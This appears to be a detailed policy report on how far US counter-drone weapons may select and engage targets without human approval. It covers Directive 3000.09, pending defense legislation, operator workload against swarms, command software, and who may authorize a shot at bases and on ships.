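When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also told them that the Pentagon released it then because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. His description of the new version fits the rule on human judgment and the basic definitions, but fits the rules for defensive weapons less well.

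| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt supervised weapons | Anything except people | "Materiel targets" |
| Location of the weapon | On board the crewed platform or, as Scharre reads it, at the staffed base | Also elsewhere, as part of a network |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |
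| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms are exempt only if designed not to select new targets | No such clause |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

Scharre says the change to "materiel targets" simplified the wording without changing the substance. The 2012 version already allowed exempt weapons to select crewed aircraft, since it excluded only people as targets.

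The directive now also permits networked defense, so a base can put an automatic interceptor launcher on a hill several miles away and control it over a data link. Scharre reads the 2012 version as requiring people at the weapon's location, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2012 text doesn't explicitly require this for bases, but it does limit ships and vehicles to "onboard defense".

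Operators at a base can supervise a launcher on a hill only while the communications link works. Under the directive, operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even when the weapon system fails, and degraded communications are listed among the causes of failure. To count as operator-supervised, the launcher probably has to stop firing by itself when it loses contact with the base. If it kept selecting targets with nobody able to intervene, it would no longer be operator-supervised and would need senior review.

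The same reasoning limits the effect of dropping the 2012 clause on lost communications. That clause let semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, skip senior review only if they were designed not to engage, after losing contact, any target that an authorized person hadn't selected. The current text has no equivalent, but a drone meant to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. It still needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

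The 2023 version tightened the policy by adding a definition of "specific target group" that rules out whole types of target. Scharre regards this as the version's most significant clarification. Without it, the Pentagon could have called a gun semi-autonomous because an operator had set it to shoot all drones of one model.

### Whether a human is "always in the loop"

In June 2026, a Pentagon official defended the policy in a statement to the news site NOTUS, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

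Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and engage targets without a person approving each one, and it exempts several kinds of these weapons from senior review. The exemption for jamming does not require a supervisor. The Phalanx, in automatic mode, has engaged targets without individual approval for decades.

The official's statement that a person is "always in the loop" is easier to defend if it means only that a person decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. The official also said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, and the directive supports this. But most people would take "always in the loop" to mean much more. The phrase "critical operational decisions" doesn't clarify the statement, because the official did not say whether firing at one drone in a swarm is a critical decision.

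### The dispute over human judgment

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers national policies like the directive inadequate. It wants binding international law that requires meaningful human control over the use of force and bans autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, as it is now doing, or waive the senior review. And because the directive sets no minimum for "appropriate" human judgment, outsiders can rarely show that a weapon falls short.

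Some members of Congress have similar worries. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. This argument is weaker for counter-drone weapons because their intended targets are machines. Stopping a drone without risking a pilot might make escalation less likely. The more relevant danger at a defended base is that the software will target the wrong aircraft.

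Defenders of the policy find its flexibility useful. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Pentagon drafted the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to put reliability first. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Just Security argues for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

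A firmer rule for defensive weapons would be hard to write. If the Pentagon required a person to approve each target, crews would have to stop using the Phalanx's automatic mode, which exists because a missile may leave them only seconds to respond. If it allowed automatic fire whenever a person had set the limits beforehand, a gun near an airfield could be left on for a month to fire at anything small and slow. A useful standard would have to depend on how much time the defenders have and what else is flying nearby. The directive's time-critical condition does not specify how little time the defenders must have, and its check on risks to non-targets is reserved for senior review.

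Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining in law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

Congress is considering such rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10, 2026. According to Liang, the section on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text.

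The section would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by revising the directive. It would also require that weapons:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give operators adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

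The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and report incidents to Congress. For counter-drone weapons, the records and the database may matter most. If an automatic gun fired at a friendly helicopter, investigators could use the records to see why the software had selected the helicopter, and other bases could learn from the mistake through the database.

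The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technologies and did not try to restrict the weapons as such. Its text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, according to NOTUS, doesn't spell out what that judgment would look like. The required features would help a person step in, but the text would not specify when someone has to.

The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it would leave the details to the Pentagon. The directive is already being revised, so if the House version prevails, the main result for defensive weapons may be another order to revise it.

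The House version, H.R. 8800, and the Senate version, S. 4784 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), both ran into disputes over other matters. In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill over the war in Iran. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). House leaders also arranged to attach a contested voting bill, the SAVE America Act, which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass.

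The bill was apparently still pending in the fall. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, was addressed to the leaders of both armed services committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a spending summary available in mid-November, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. There was no sign by December 6 that the bill had become law, and the two chambers would still have to agree on which rules for autonomous weapons to keep.

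## How drone speed and numbers limit human decisions

Directive 3000.09 leaves "time-critical" and "saturation" undefined, but a short calculation shows roughly when an operator no longer has time to approve each shot.

### The time budget

The time available for decisions depends on how far away the defenders detect a drone, how close they can safely let it come, and how fast it flies:

*time available = (detection range − minimum safe range) ÷ speed*

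The minimum safe range is the distance inside which shooting the drone down no longer protects the site, for example because its explosives would still land there. The number of targets that one operator can approve is then:

*approvals = time available ÷ seconds per decision*

Suppose a radar detects a drone 3,000 meters away, flying toward it at 30 meters per second (67 mph), and the crew must stop the drone before it comes within 300 meters. These figures don't describe any particular US system. The drone covers the 2,700 meters in 90 seconds, so an operator who takes ten seconds per decision can approve nine targets. If twenty drones arrive together, the operator has 4.5 seconds for each.

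The table keeps the 300-meter minimum and the ten-second decision and varies the rest.

| Target | Detected at | Speed | Time available | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 3 km | 30 m/s | 90 s | 9 |
| Small drone, detected late | 1 km | 30 m/s | 23 s | 2 |
| Shahed-type drone | 3 km | 63 m/s | 43 s | 4 |
| Sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 300 m/s | 82 s | 8 |

The missile flies ten times as fast as the small drone, but if a ship's radar first detects it at 25 km, the crew has 82 seconds before it arrives, about as much time as the drone allows. (The missile crosses the Phalanx's effective range in the last five of those seconds.) The pressure to let software fire at drones therefore comes mainly from how late they are detected and how many there are.

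The formula overstates the time defenders have because it leaves none for an interceptor to reach the drone or for a second shot. The count must also include every track that needs a decision, even birds and friendly drones. Adding ten harmless tracks to the twenty hostile ones would cut the operator's time to three seconds per track.

However, the formula assumes that all the drones arrive at once. If they came ten seconds apart, one operator could keep up for as long as his or her concentration lasted. An attacker who wants to overwhelm the operator therefore has to coordinate many drones to arrive close together.

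### How many drones arrive at once

Published figures for US sites are mostly totals. DefenseScoop's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* reports that federal agencies detected more than 1,600 unauthorized drones during the 2026 World Cup. That averages between three and four drones per city per day over six weeks and 11 US host cities, which one operator could handle easily if they came separately.

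The same article mentions hundreds of unexplained incursions around the country over the past few years, some reportedly involving coordinated swarms, but does not give the swarms' sizes. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes a recent surge in incursions over sensitive US sites, also without numbers.

On August 4, 2026, five quadcopters took off from a Maryland cornfield and attacked an old tank after an operator touched a controller once, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. The drones arranged their own formation, and no pilot flew any of them. A defender with the 90 seconds from the first example would have 18 seconds to decide on each drone, which is enough. If the drones were detected at 1 km, the defender would have less than five seconds for each.

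Exercises provide more information about the variety of drones in an attack than about their number. In September 2025, special forces soldiers staged a mock drone attack on an airfield at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida during an exercise called Operation Clear Horizon. Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) lists small and large drones, some steered through fiber-optic cable or the cellular network, but does not report how many flew at once.

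As combat examples, officials cite growing drone swarms in Ukraine and the Middle East. Like the World Cup figure, the nightly totals that governments publish don't show how many drones reached one defended site within the same minute or two.

### How well people decide with many tracks

A 2003 Navy experiment tested a situation close to the worked example. In *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)*, St. John, Kobus and Morrison (2003) had eight people play an air-defense commander on a computer. The players had to identify each aircraft, warn off threatening ones and shoot down any that ignored the warning. Each 75-second wave had 6, 12, 18 or 24 aircraft, which left between 12.5 and about three seconds per aircraft. The worked example's rate of 20 drones in 90 seconds falls between those of the 12- and 18-aircraft waves.

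On most of the seven performance measures, every increase in the number of aircraft made the results significantly worse. Players responded more slowly, scored lower and made more mistakes. Ambiguous aircraft hurt performance more when the screen was already full, as did a second task that required players to remember spoken reports about the ship's condition. Some players coped by largely ignoring the second task, which at a real base could mean missing a message that a helicopter is on its way in.

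In an earlier pilot test without the 24-aircraft waves, players did not report a significantly higher workload with 12 aircraft than with six. In the main experiment, however, most measures had already worsened at 12, so operators may not notice when their performance starts to decline.

The experiment has limits. Its purpose was to test brain and body sensors, the players' practice ranged from two hours to more than 100, and no lives depended on their decisions.

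A German laboratory later adapted the same game to drones. In *Workload-dependent hemispheric asymmetries during the emotion-cognition interaction*, Lingelbach, Gado and colleagues (2023) asked 18 civilians to sort birds, registered drones and unregistered drones near an airport, and to repel the unregistered ones that came too close. Each one-minute trial had either 12 or 36 objects, usually with recorded speech playing to distract the players. With 36 objects, they were slower and less accurate and reported more effort. The accuracy score mixes missed drones with false alarms, so it does not show whether overloaded people tend to let hostile drones through or to repel harmless ones, a difference that matters a lot for a base with friendly aircraft nearby.

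People can make wrong decisions even when they have enough time. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes a threat-classification game with a fixed decision tree based on factors such as speed, altitude and identification replies. A player who follows the tree perfectly catches 87% of the threats and wrongly flags 4.6% of the harmless objects. Applied to twenty hostile and twenty harmless tracks, those rates would mean two or three missed threats and about one false alarm, even without time pressure. The researchers expected players under a heavier load to skip steps or fail to reach some objects.

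Checking drones by camera adds another limit, because a person can look closely at only one picture at a time. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ten operators each watched video from three drones while guarding a building, following a vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Three completed the four-minute scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up. Their job was harder than confirming that a dot is a drone, so the result suggests that counter-drone operators could be overloaded but doesn't establish it.

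None of these experiments tested trained US crews on a working counter-drone system. They are good evidence that accuracy falls as the number of tracks rises, but they don't show how many tracks would cause a real crew to fail.

### What each remedy gains and gives up

Defenders can detect drones earlier, decide faster, add operators, approve a group at once, or approve engagements in advance.

One operator who spends ten seconds on each of the twenty drones needs 200 seconds, so the crew would have to detect them at 6.3 km instead of 3 km. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told CTC at West Point, the military academy's terrorism research center, that he wants to place sensors outside a base's perimeter to "increase our decision space". After the Florida exercise, Ross also called for neighboring bases to share tracking data, Defense One reported.

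Detecting drones earlier lets a person keep deciding on each target, but that person may have worse evidence. One passive radar the task force is testing gives only a rough location. A camera may not show whether a speck 6 km away is a drone or a bird.

An early approval can also go out of date. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a team of air and ground robots that needed a supervisor's authorization before acting on a detected threat. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor answered within ten seconds, but in none when the answer took 20 seconds, because the software had discarded the threat data as too old. Designers could have the software keep the data longer, but a drone flying at 30 meters per second moves 600 meters in 20 seconds.

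Better screens can shorten each decision. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, warn that operators may have only a few tens of seconds for everything from detection to response. They recommend that selecting a track automatically point a camera at it, and that the screen show the latest image, the track's history and any radio identification together. If this cut each decision from ten seconds to five, one operator could approve action against 18 drones in 90 seconds. Most of the time saved would come from less clicking and searching, so the operator would give up little judgment but would depend more on the software's choice of evidence.

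Adding operators multiplies the time available for decisions. At ten seconds per drone, three operators could approve shots at all twenty, but a hundred drones would require twelve operators. They would have to divide up the airspace so that two of them don't shoot at the same drone or each leave it to the other. A commander would also have to give engagement authority to more people, who would probably be more junior.

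Staffing is a constraint. In March 2026, the head of US Northern Command, which defends the homeland, told Congress that the command had one deployable counter-drone kit with a crew of 11, according to DroneXL. If that crew worked in three shifts, three or four people at a time would have to handle every job, from maintaining the radar to approving shots.

Group approval saves much more time. An operator who selects twenty drones flying together can spend 30 seconds on that one decision and still have a minute left. The weapon remains semi-autonomous, but the operator does not examine each drone individually. If each track is 99% likely to be hostile, and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the twenty is not hostile.

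ZME Science describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that offers some support for handling drones in groups. People directing a swarm of their own robots found its size less taxing than the complexity of the mission and the design of the system. But an operator facing hostile drones has to work out which ones belong together, and the group may split up a few seconds later.

With advance approval, no person decides on each individual attack. A commander might authorize a gun to fire at any small object that enters a certain block of airspace between midnight and 4 a.m. The gun would then be autonomous under the directive, and only its speed would limit the number of engagements.

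The commander cannot judge a situation that nobody foresaw, such as a police drone searching for a missing person at 2 a.m. A supervisor with a stop button is of limited help, because the supervisor has the same 4.5 seconds per drone to spot a wrong target. Supervision failed even in slower conditions in 2003, when the Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft.

### The case for automatic firing and the reply

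Senior officers have made the swarm argument for years. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that crews had no authority to take the human out of the loop and that Pentagon policy required a person to authorize the engagement at some point (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). This was too strict as a description of the directive, since the Phalanx had been exempt for years, but it may well have been true of what counter-drone crews were permitted to do.

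Pelini also said that against future swarms of hundreds or even thousands of drones, a system would need to offer the operator solutions as fast as possible or "operate within a set of parameters", according to DefenceTalk. Letting a system operate within set parameters amounts to approving its actions in advance.

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wanted systems that identify the threat accurately and then "auto-select the right interceptor", according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. The article describes the aim as defenses trustworthy enough to destroy drones without involving a human.

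The argument depends on accurate identification, which Gainey presented as a goal. Software is fast enough. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, it produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams, Henley (2025) reports. According to DefenseScoop, the software made errors about as often as people did, but only about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were viable, and a single fix would have raised that to more than 90%. The experiment tested planning for air battles, so the percentages don't carry over to drones, but it does show that software can be fast without being reliable.

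Gainey also gave the main reply to the argument, saying that adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying only on autonomous weapons. The arithmetic supports this for a swarm of five or even twenty drones, but not for a hundred. A single operator would have to start making decisions when the hundred drones were 30 km away, and existing defenses have trouble detecting small drones at all.

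Distant sensors also don't help if the drones take off close to the fence. Ross proposes going after the pilot, and he described a recent case in which a team found the control station at a military installation and caught the person using it. But a local search would not have found every pilot in the Florida exercise, because some were in Colorado.

The weapon's speed also limits automatic firing. If a gun needs eight seconds to turn, fire and check each drone, it can engage 11 drones in 90 seconds, only two more than a person can approve at ten seconds each. Automation helps much more when many interceptors are ready to launch, or when a microwave weapon can disable several drones at once.

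A commander could combine the two positions by keeping the automatic mode off until the number of incoming tracks exceeds what the crew can approve. That would confine automatic fire to something like saturation attacks. But an attacker could trigger the switch with cheap decoys, perhaps while the base's own drones were returning.

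## What US command software automates and who approves firing

An operator can approve a shot in ten seconds only if software has already turned the sensor data into a short list of tracks and weapons. US forces rely mainly on two programs for this. The Army has long used Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2), from Northrop Grumman. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, is now buying Lattice, from Anduril. The Pentagon describes both programs as helping a person who decides what to engage. The manufacturers make more ambitious claims and are often vague about who selects the target.

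### Two programs for the same job

Northrop Grumman fielded FAAD C2 in 1993 to coordinate short-range air defenses. The company later extended it to counter rockets and mortars, so the C-RAM guns use this software. In 2016, it began adding drones at the request of the US command for the Middle East. Since 2020, FAAD C2 has been the main software connecting the Pentagon's counter-drone systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army's command system for counter-drone defense* (2024).

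In November 2025, Anduril announced that the Army had chosen Lattice as its next fire control platform for counter-drone work. JIATF 401 then picked it as a common system for the military and other federal agencies. The first order was worth $87 million, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril's first task order under new enterprise agreement*. The agreement behind it allows up to $20 billion in purchases, including hardware and support. Brigadier General Ross, the task force's director, said testing had shown the need for a common command system, according to C-UAS Hub's *JIATF-401 launches $20B contract vehicle to expand C-UAS command system*. These purchases don't mean every base has replaced FAAD C2.

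### From sensor data to a fire order

**Merging sensor data** happens without operator input. If a radar reports an object to the northeast and a radio sensor picks up a control signal from the same direction, the software determines whether they come from one drone or two. In a 2012 description available from the Federation of American Scientists, the Army already credited FAAD C2 with "automated air track information". Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, lists radar, acoustic, camera and electronic warfare sensors among the system's inputs in its data sheet, *Forward Area Air Defense/Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar Command and Control* (2020). Mistakes at this step can be hard to notice. If the software merges two drones into one track, the operator has only one target to approve.

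**Classifying tracks** still involves the operator. Oo, Dove and colleagues studied the FAAD C2 screen at the US Military Academy for *Securing the Skies* (2025). A new aircraft appears in yellow, meaning "unknown", to show that the operator has not yet assessed it. The researchers prepared with only 12 hours of training, in two six-hour blocks, which they describe as comparable to what soldiers get before deploying to a combat zone.

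**Ranking threats** is more automated. The researchers wanted the screen to automatically open the details of any aircraft that exceeds a set speed and is heading for the base. Northrop Grumman responded with a feature that opens the details of new hostile or suspect tracks and shows how dangerous each might be. The operator spends less time searching but may pay less attention to everything else. The researchers' rule would not flag a slow drone circling the base, so the operator could miss it.

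An experimental version with this and five other changes scored 69 out of 100 on the researchers' own scale, up from 57 for the fielded software. The scale includes the time operators take to decide to fire. Nobody had tested the full set of changes in the field, so the gain might be smaller in a real attack.

**Proposing an effector** is also largely automated. According to Northrop Grumman, FAAD C2 takes a ranked list of threats, checks which sensors and weapons are free, and draws up a plan that assigns and schedules guns, missiles and lasers. It also checks whether friendly aircraft are in the way or could be by the end of the engagement. For example, a helicopter 600 meters from an interceptor's path and flying at 60 meters per second could reach the path in ten seconds. If the interceptor needs 12 seconds to arrive, the shot isn't safe, even though the path is clear at launch. For interceptors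 that can change course, the software can plot a route around the helicopter.

In 2024, Northrop Grumman announced an AI upgrade called the Advanced Battle Manager and said the Army would deploy it shortly. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that it could produce a plan in under a quarter of a second, and an executive promised soldiers more time to save lives "with a single click". If the operator takes ten seconds to check the plan, the software accounts for less than 3% of the total time, so any large further saving has to come from shortening the operator's check.

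**Passing the fire order** normally starts with the operator. FAAD C2 has alerts for "engagement authorizations" and a "Fire Order Menu" that lists the available weapons, according to Oo and colleagues. The software then sends the order and the target's position to the weapon. This fits Colonel Pelini's 2021 account that a person had to authorize the engagement. But the menu does not prove that every weapon connected to FAAD C2 always needs a person's approval to fire, because some, such as the Phalanx, have their own automatic modes.

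It is harder to tell what Lattice leaves to the operator. In *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program* (ASDNews, 2025), Anduril says the Army program built on Lattice automates fire control and lets one operator manage several threats at once. Automating fire control could mean that the software aims and times a shot at a target the operator has picked, or that it picks the target too. The announcement doesn't specify which, and it warns of swarms that strike "before human decision loops close".

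Pentagon officials describe a narrower role for AI. JIATF 401's handbook describes it as a tool for sorting and correlating data and flagging anomalies, not for deciding what to engage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. The handbook is advice to users, so it does not establish what Lattice can do.

The "single click" makes the difference between helping and deciding less clear. An operator who approves fifteen listed tracks with one click has arguably selected them all. If a sixteenth drone then appears and the software adds it to the plan without asking, the software has selected that one. Neither company's published material explains what happens to late arrivals. (Whether the directive treats command software as part of a weapon is a separate question.)

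The performance figures aren't enough to show how much to trust the software. FAAD C2 has supported more than 400 intercepts of rockets and mortars without a friendly-fire incident, according to Army figures that Oo and colleagues cite. That record is good but doesn't cover drones, which are harder than rockets and mortars to tell from friendly aircraft. Anduril reports that Lattice achieved four kills in four attempts during a week at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would get four out of four about a quarter of the time.

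### SMASH, a rifle sight that times the shot

A weapon can automate firing and still leave target selection to a person. One example is SMASH, a computerized rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. US airmen practiced with the SMASH 2000L version in Wyoming in May 2026, shooting at balloons carried by a drone, according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop.

The shooter points the rifle at a drone and presses a button to lock the sight onto it. The sight's camera and software then follow the drone and calculate where the rifle has to point. When the shooter squeezes and holds the trigger, the sight delays the shot until the rifle is lined up for a hit.

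Timing matters because a small drone can move several times its own width while the bullet is in the air. If a quadcopter is crossing 200 meters away at 15 meters per second (34 mph), it moves almost four meters, perhaps ten times its width, in the quarter of a second or so that a rifle bullet takes to arrive. A soldier would have to judge this lead by eye and fire at the right moment. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that, according to JIATF 401's handbook, rifles can have difficulty hitting drones at night. A sight that relies on a camera also has to be able to see the drone.

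Under Directive 3000.09, a rifle with this sight is semi-autonomous. The software chooses when to fire, but only while the shooter holds the trigger, and only at the drone the shooter locked onto. Releasing the trigger cancels the shot. The sight does not identify whose drone it is, so if the shooter locks onto a friendly one by mistake, the software makes hitting it more likely.

### Lasers that hold their aim

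A laser depends even more on automatic aiming. The operator typically picks a track on a screen, looks at the drone through a camera and designates it as the target, sometimes choosing a particular spot on it. The software then keeps the laser aimed at that spot, and the operator gives the command to fire.

Nobody could steer the beam by hand. To stay within five centimeters of a spot one kilometer away, it must be aimed to within about 0.003 degrees. If the drone is crossing at 15 meters per second, the mount must also turn almost a degree per second. If the beam needs five seconds to burn through, it must stay on that spot while the drone flies 75 meters.

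During those five seconds, a laser operator can still stop the attack, whereas a gun crew can't recall shells already fired. An operator who notices after two seconds that the target has a friendly marking can switch off the beam, possibly before it has done serious damage. This works only if the operator keeps watching the picture, and it doesn't help an aircraft that has already crossed the beam behind the drone.

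The laser is semi-autonomous as long as the operator selects each drone or a specific group of them. If the first drone falls and the software moves the beam to a second one that the operator had already queued, the laser is still semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the software chose the second drone from the other tracks, even though the beam control works the same way.

Federal officials have also examined the hazard lasers pose to aircraft, partly because lasers have been used near the southern border. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that a safety assessment of the Pentagon's laser is complete. Such an assessment can limit where and when a crew uses the laser, but it doesn't replace the decision to fire at a particular drone.

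### Who can approve a shot at a deployed base

At a base overseas, the authority to engage targets starts with commanders well above the operator. The fullest public account is the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that explains existing doctrine but is not authoritative. The commander of the joint force in a region appoints an area air defense commander, who has the authority to identify tracks, commit weapons to them and engage them. That officer may delegate this authority to a regional or sector commander, and from there to the units that operate the weapons. The advisory recommends delegating it to the "lowest practical level".

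Authority over small drones often goes to the individual services. A base commander can then receive permission to use the base's own weapons inside a base defense zone, which is airspace no larger than those weapons can cover. The zone has its own rules for how aircraft enter, leave and are identified. The commander directs the defense through an operations center and, if the orders allow it, can let the duty officer there approve shots.

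Without such delegation, the crew might have to call a sector headquarters and wait 40 seconds for an answer. That would leave 50 of its 90 seconds, enough to approve firing at five drones instead of nine if each approval takes ten seconds. But the headquarters may know about a friendly flight that the base is unaware of, so the base needs that information before it takes over the decision.

After delegating authority, the theater's air defense commander still sets the conditions under which others may use it, and can take over a base's weapons if the wider force needs them. The weapon control orders (hold, tight and free) also continue to apply.

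The right of self-defense applies even under weapons hold. According to the U.S. Air Force, it may or may not extend to defending others, and local instructions normally specify whether it does. A crew might therefore be free to shoot at a drone diving on its own position but need approval to shoot at one heading for a neighboring unit.

A more junior person who may approve shots, such as a sergeant, still has to select the targets. Software may select them only if the crew also has permission to use an automatic mode.

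### Who can approve a shot on a ship

The captain of a Navy ship is responsible for defending it and doesn't need permission from a higher headquarters to do so. Since the captain can't always be in the combat information center, he or she normally authorizes a tactical action officer on watch to release weapons under standing orders. Console operators carry out that officer's orders or act within limits set beforehand.

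When ships sail as a group, one commander usually coordinates air defense for all of them. The Navy favors "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own initiative, keep the commander informed and continue unless the commander objects. The commander can therefore stop an engagement, but the ship doesn't have to wait for approval.

Command by negation resembles supervising an automatic weapon, because silence counts as consent in both, but under command by negation a person on the ship still decides to shoot. If the captain puts the Phalanx in automatic mode or approves an Aegis rule that releases missiles, nobody on the ship has to make that decision for each target.

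### Who can approve a shot at a US base

According to the U.S. Air Force, a base commander in the United States acts under standing rules for the use of force or under federal law, not under the authority of the regional combatant command, unless the country's leaders have ordered otherwise or activated a war plan. The main counter-drone statute is section 130i of Title 10, which protects certain military facilities and assets.

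A commander therefore first needs to know whether the law covers the base. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* raised concerns about this system. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* quotes the inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important installations exposed. By late February, the inspector general had closed the first recommendation.

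The Pentagon's December 2025 guidance lets the service secretaries designate protected sites and delegate that power to the service chiefs, according to ExecutiveGov. Designating a site makes its defense lawful but doesn't approve any particular shot. The base commander makes that decision, and may now act beyond the fence line and treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat, according to the Department of War. A drone filming a runway from outside the base could therefore count as a threat even if it carries no explosives.

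ExecutiveGov also reports that trained and certified contractors may support counter-drone operations. "Support" could mean watching a radar screen or running a jammer, and it does not by itself give a contractor the authority to approve a shot.

Commanders in the United States also depend on other agencies. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can close airspace over a base. It has closed the airspace over the Navy's ballistic missile submarine bases in Georgia and Washington State, which reduces low flights and makes a possible threat easier to identify. The U.S. Air Force warns that coordination with local, state and federal agencies can delay a response if commanders don't arrange it in advance. There is hardly time to begin that coordination during a 90-second engagement.

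### What Hegseth's memoranda change

Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of September 28, 2026, is meant to remove a different delay, the months a base may wait for permission to install and use a counter-drone system. Officials who review these requests must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request, they must record their reasons and send them to JIATF 401. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester is to notify the defense secretary's office, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026).

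The memorandum targets four causes of delay:

- **Network approval:** a single Pentagon-wide process should cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed tests.
- **Radio spectrum:** the chief information officer must recommend ways to speed up permission to use frequencies, which radars and jammers need.
- **Weapons safety:** the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
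- **Legal review:** lawyers should generally finish within ten days of getting the information they need.

Officials may also grant temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. For example, if one base has already approved a jammer, a second base with the same setup could reuse the safety review and start with a three-month approval. Reusing the review is sensible if the two bases are alike, but a jammer that is safe in a desert may not be safe beside a busy airport. Whether reuse is safe therefore depends heavily on how strictly officials interpret "the same use".

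The corrected copy of November 5 made narrower changes than its publicity might suggest. It removes references to a deputy general counsel for certain weapons programs, according to a footnote cited by Vincent. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through JIATF 401's legal advisor. The corrected copy also drops a line saying that the deputy helps coordinate a fielding review. The instruction to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" probably dates from September, since the footnote doesn't list it among the changes.

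Neither version appears to change who must approve a shot. The memorandum does not change existing policies on operational use, including for action under section 130i, according to a Newsroom America report that comes from the Pentagon. The deadlines also suggest this, because a 30-day limit makes sense for a request to install a laser but not for a request to fire it at a drone that will arrive in 90 seconds. An officer's order to hold fire is presumably not a "denial" that has to go to JIATF 401.

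The memorandum could still affect automation indirectly. A safety official who doubts that an automatic mode is ready now has to justify a refusal in writing, but the reported provisions require no explanation for approving it. An existing review of a gun that waits for an operator should not cover a new mode in which the gun selects targets, because both the configuration and the risk have changed. Directive 3000.09's testing rules would also still apply, but they set no deadline, so officials will have to reconcile thorough tests with Hegseth's statement that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

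## Interceptor drones and munitions that home in on their own

An interceptor may take half a minute or more to reach a drone, and for much of that time an operator can still turn it away if the radio link works. In the last few seconds, onboard software usually steers the interceptor. Depending on the design, the software either finishes an attack on a target an operator picked or picks the target itself.

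### From radar cue to impact

Merops, an interceptor system the US Army uses, shows how short an interceptor's flight can be. Its radar detects the smallest drones at about three miles (4.8 km), according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat*. Suppose a drone appears at that distance and flies toward the base at 30 meters per second. If the crew takes 20 seconds to identify it and approve a launch, the drone will be 4.2 km away. An interceptor flying at 80 meters per second, roughly the top speed reported for Merops, closes the gap at 110 meters per second and meets the drone 38 seconds after launch, about 3 km from the base.

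An intercept starts with a cue, which is the drone's position, course and speed from the radar track. Software uses the cue to calculate where the interceptor can meet the drone. A person with engagement authority normally approves the launch.

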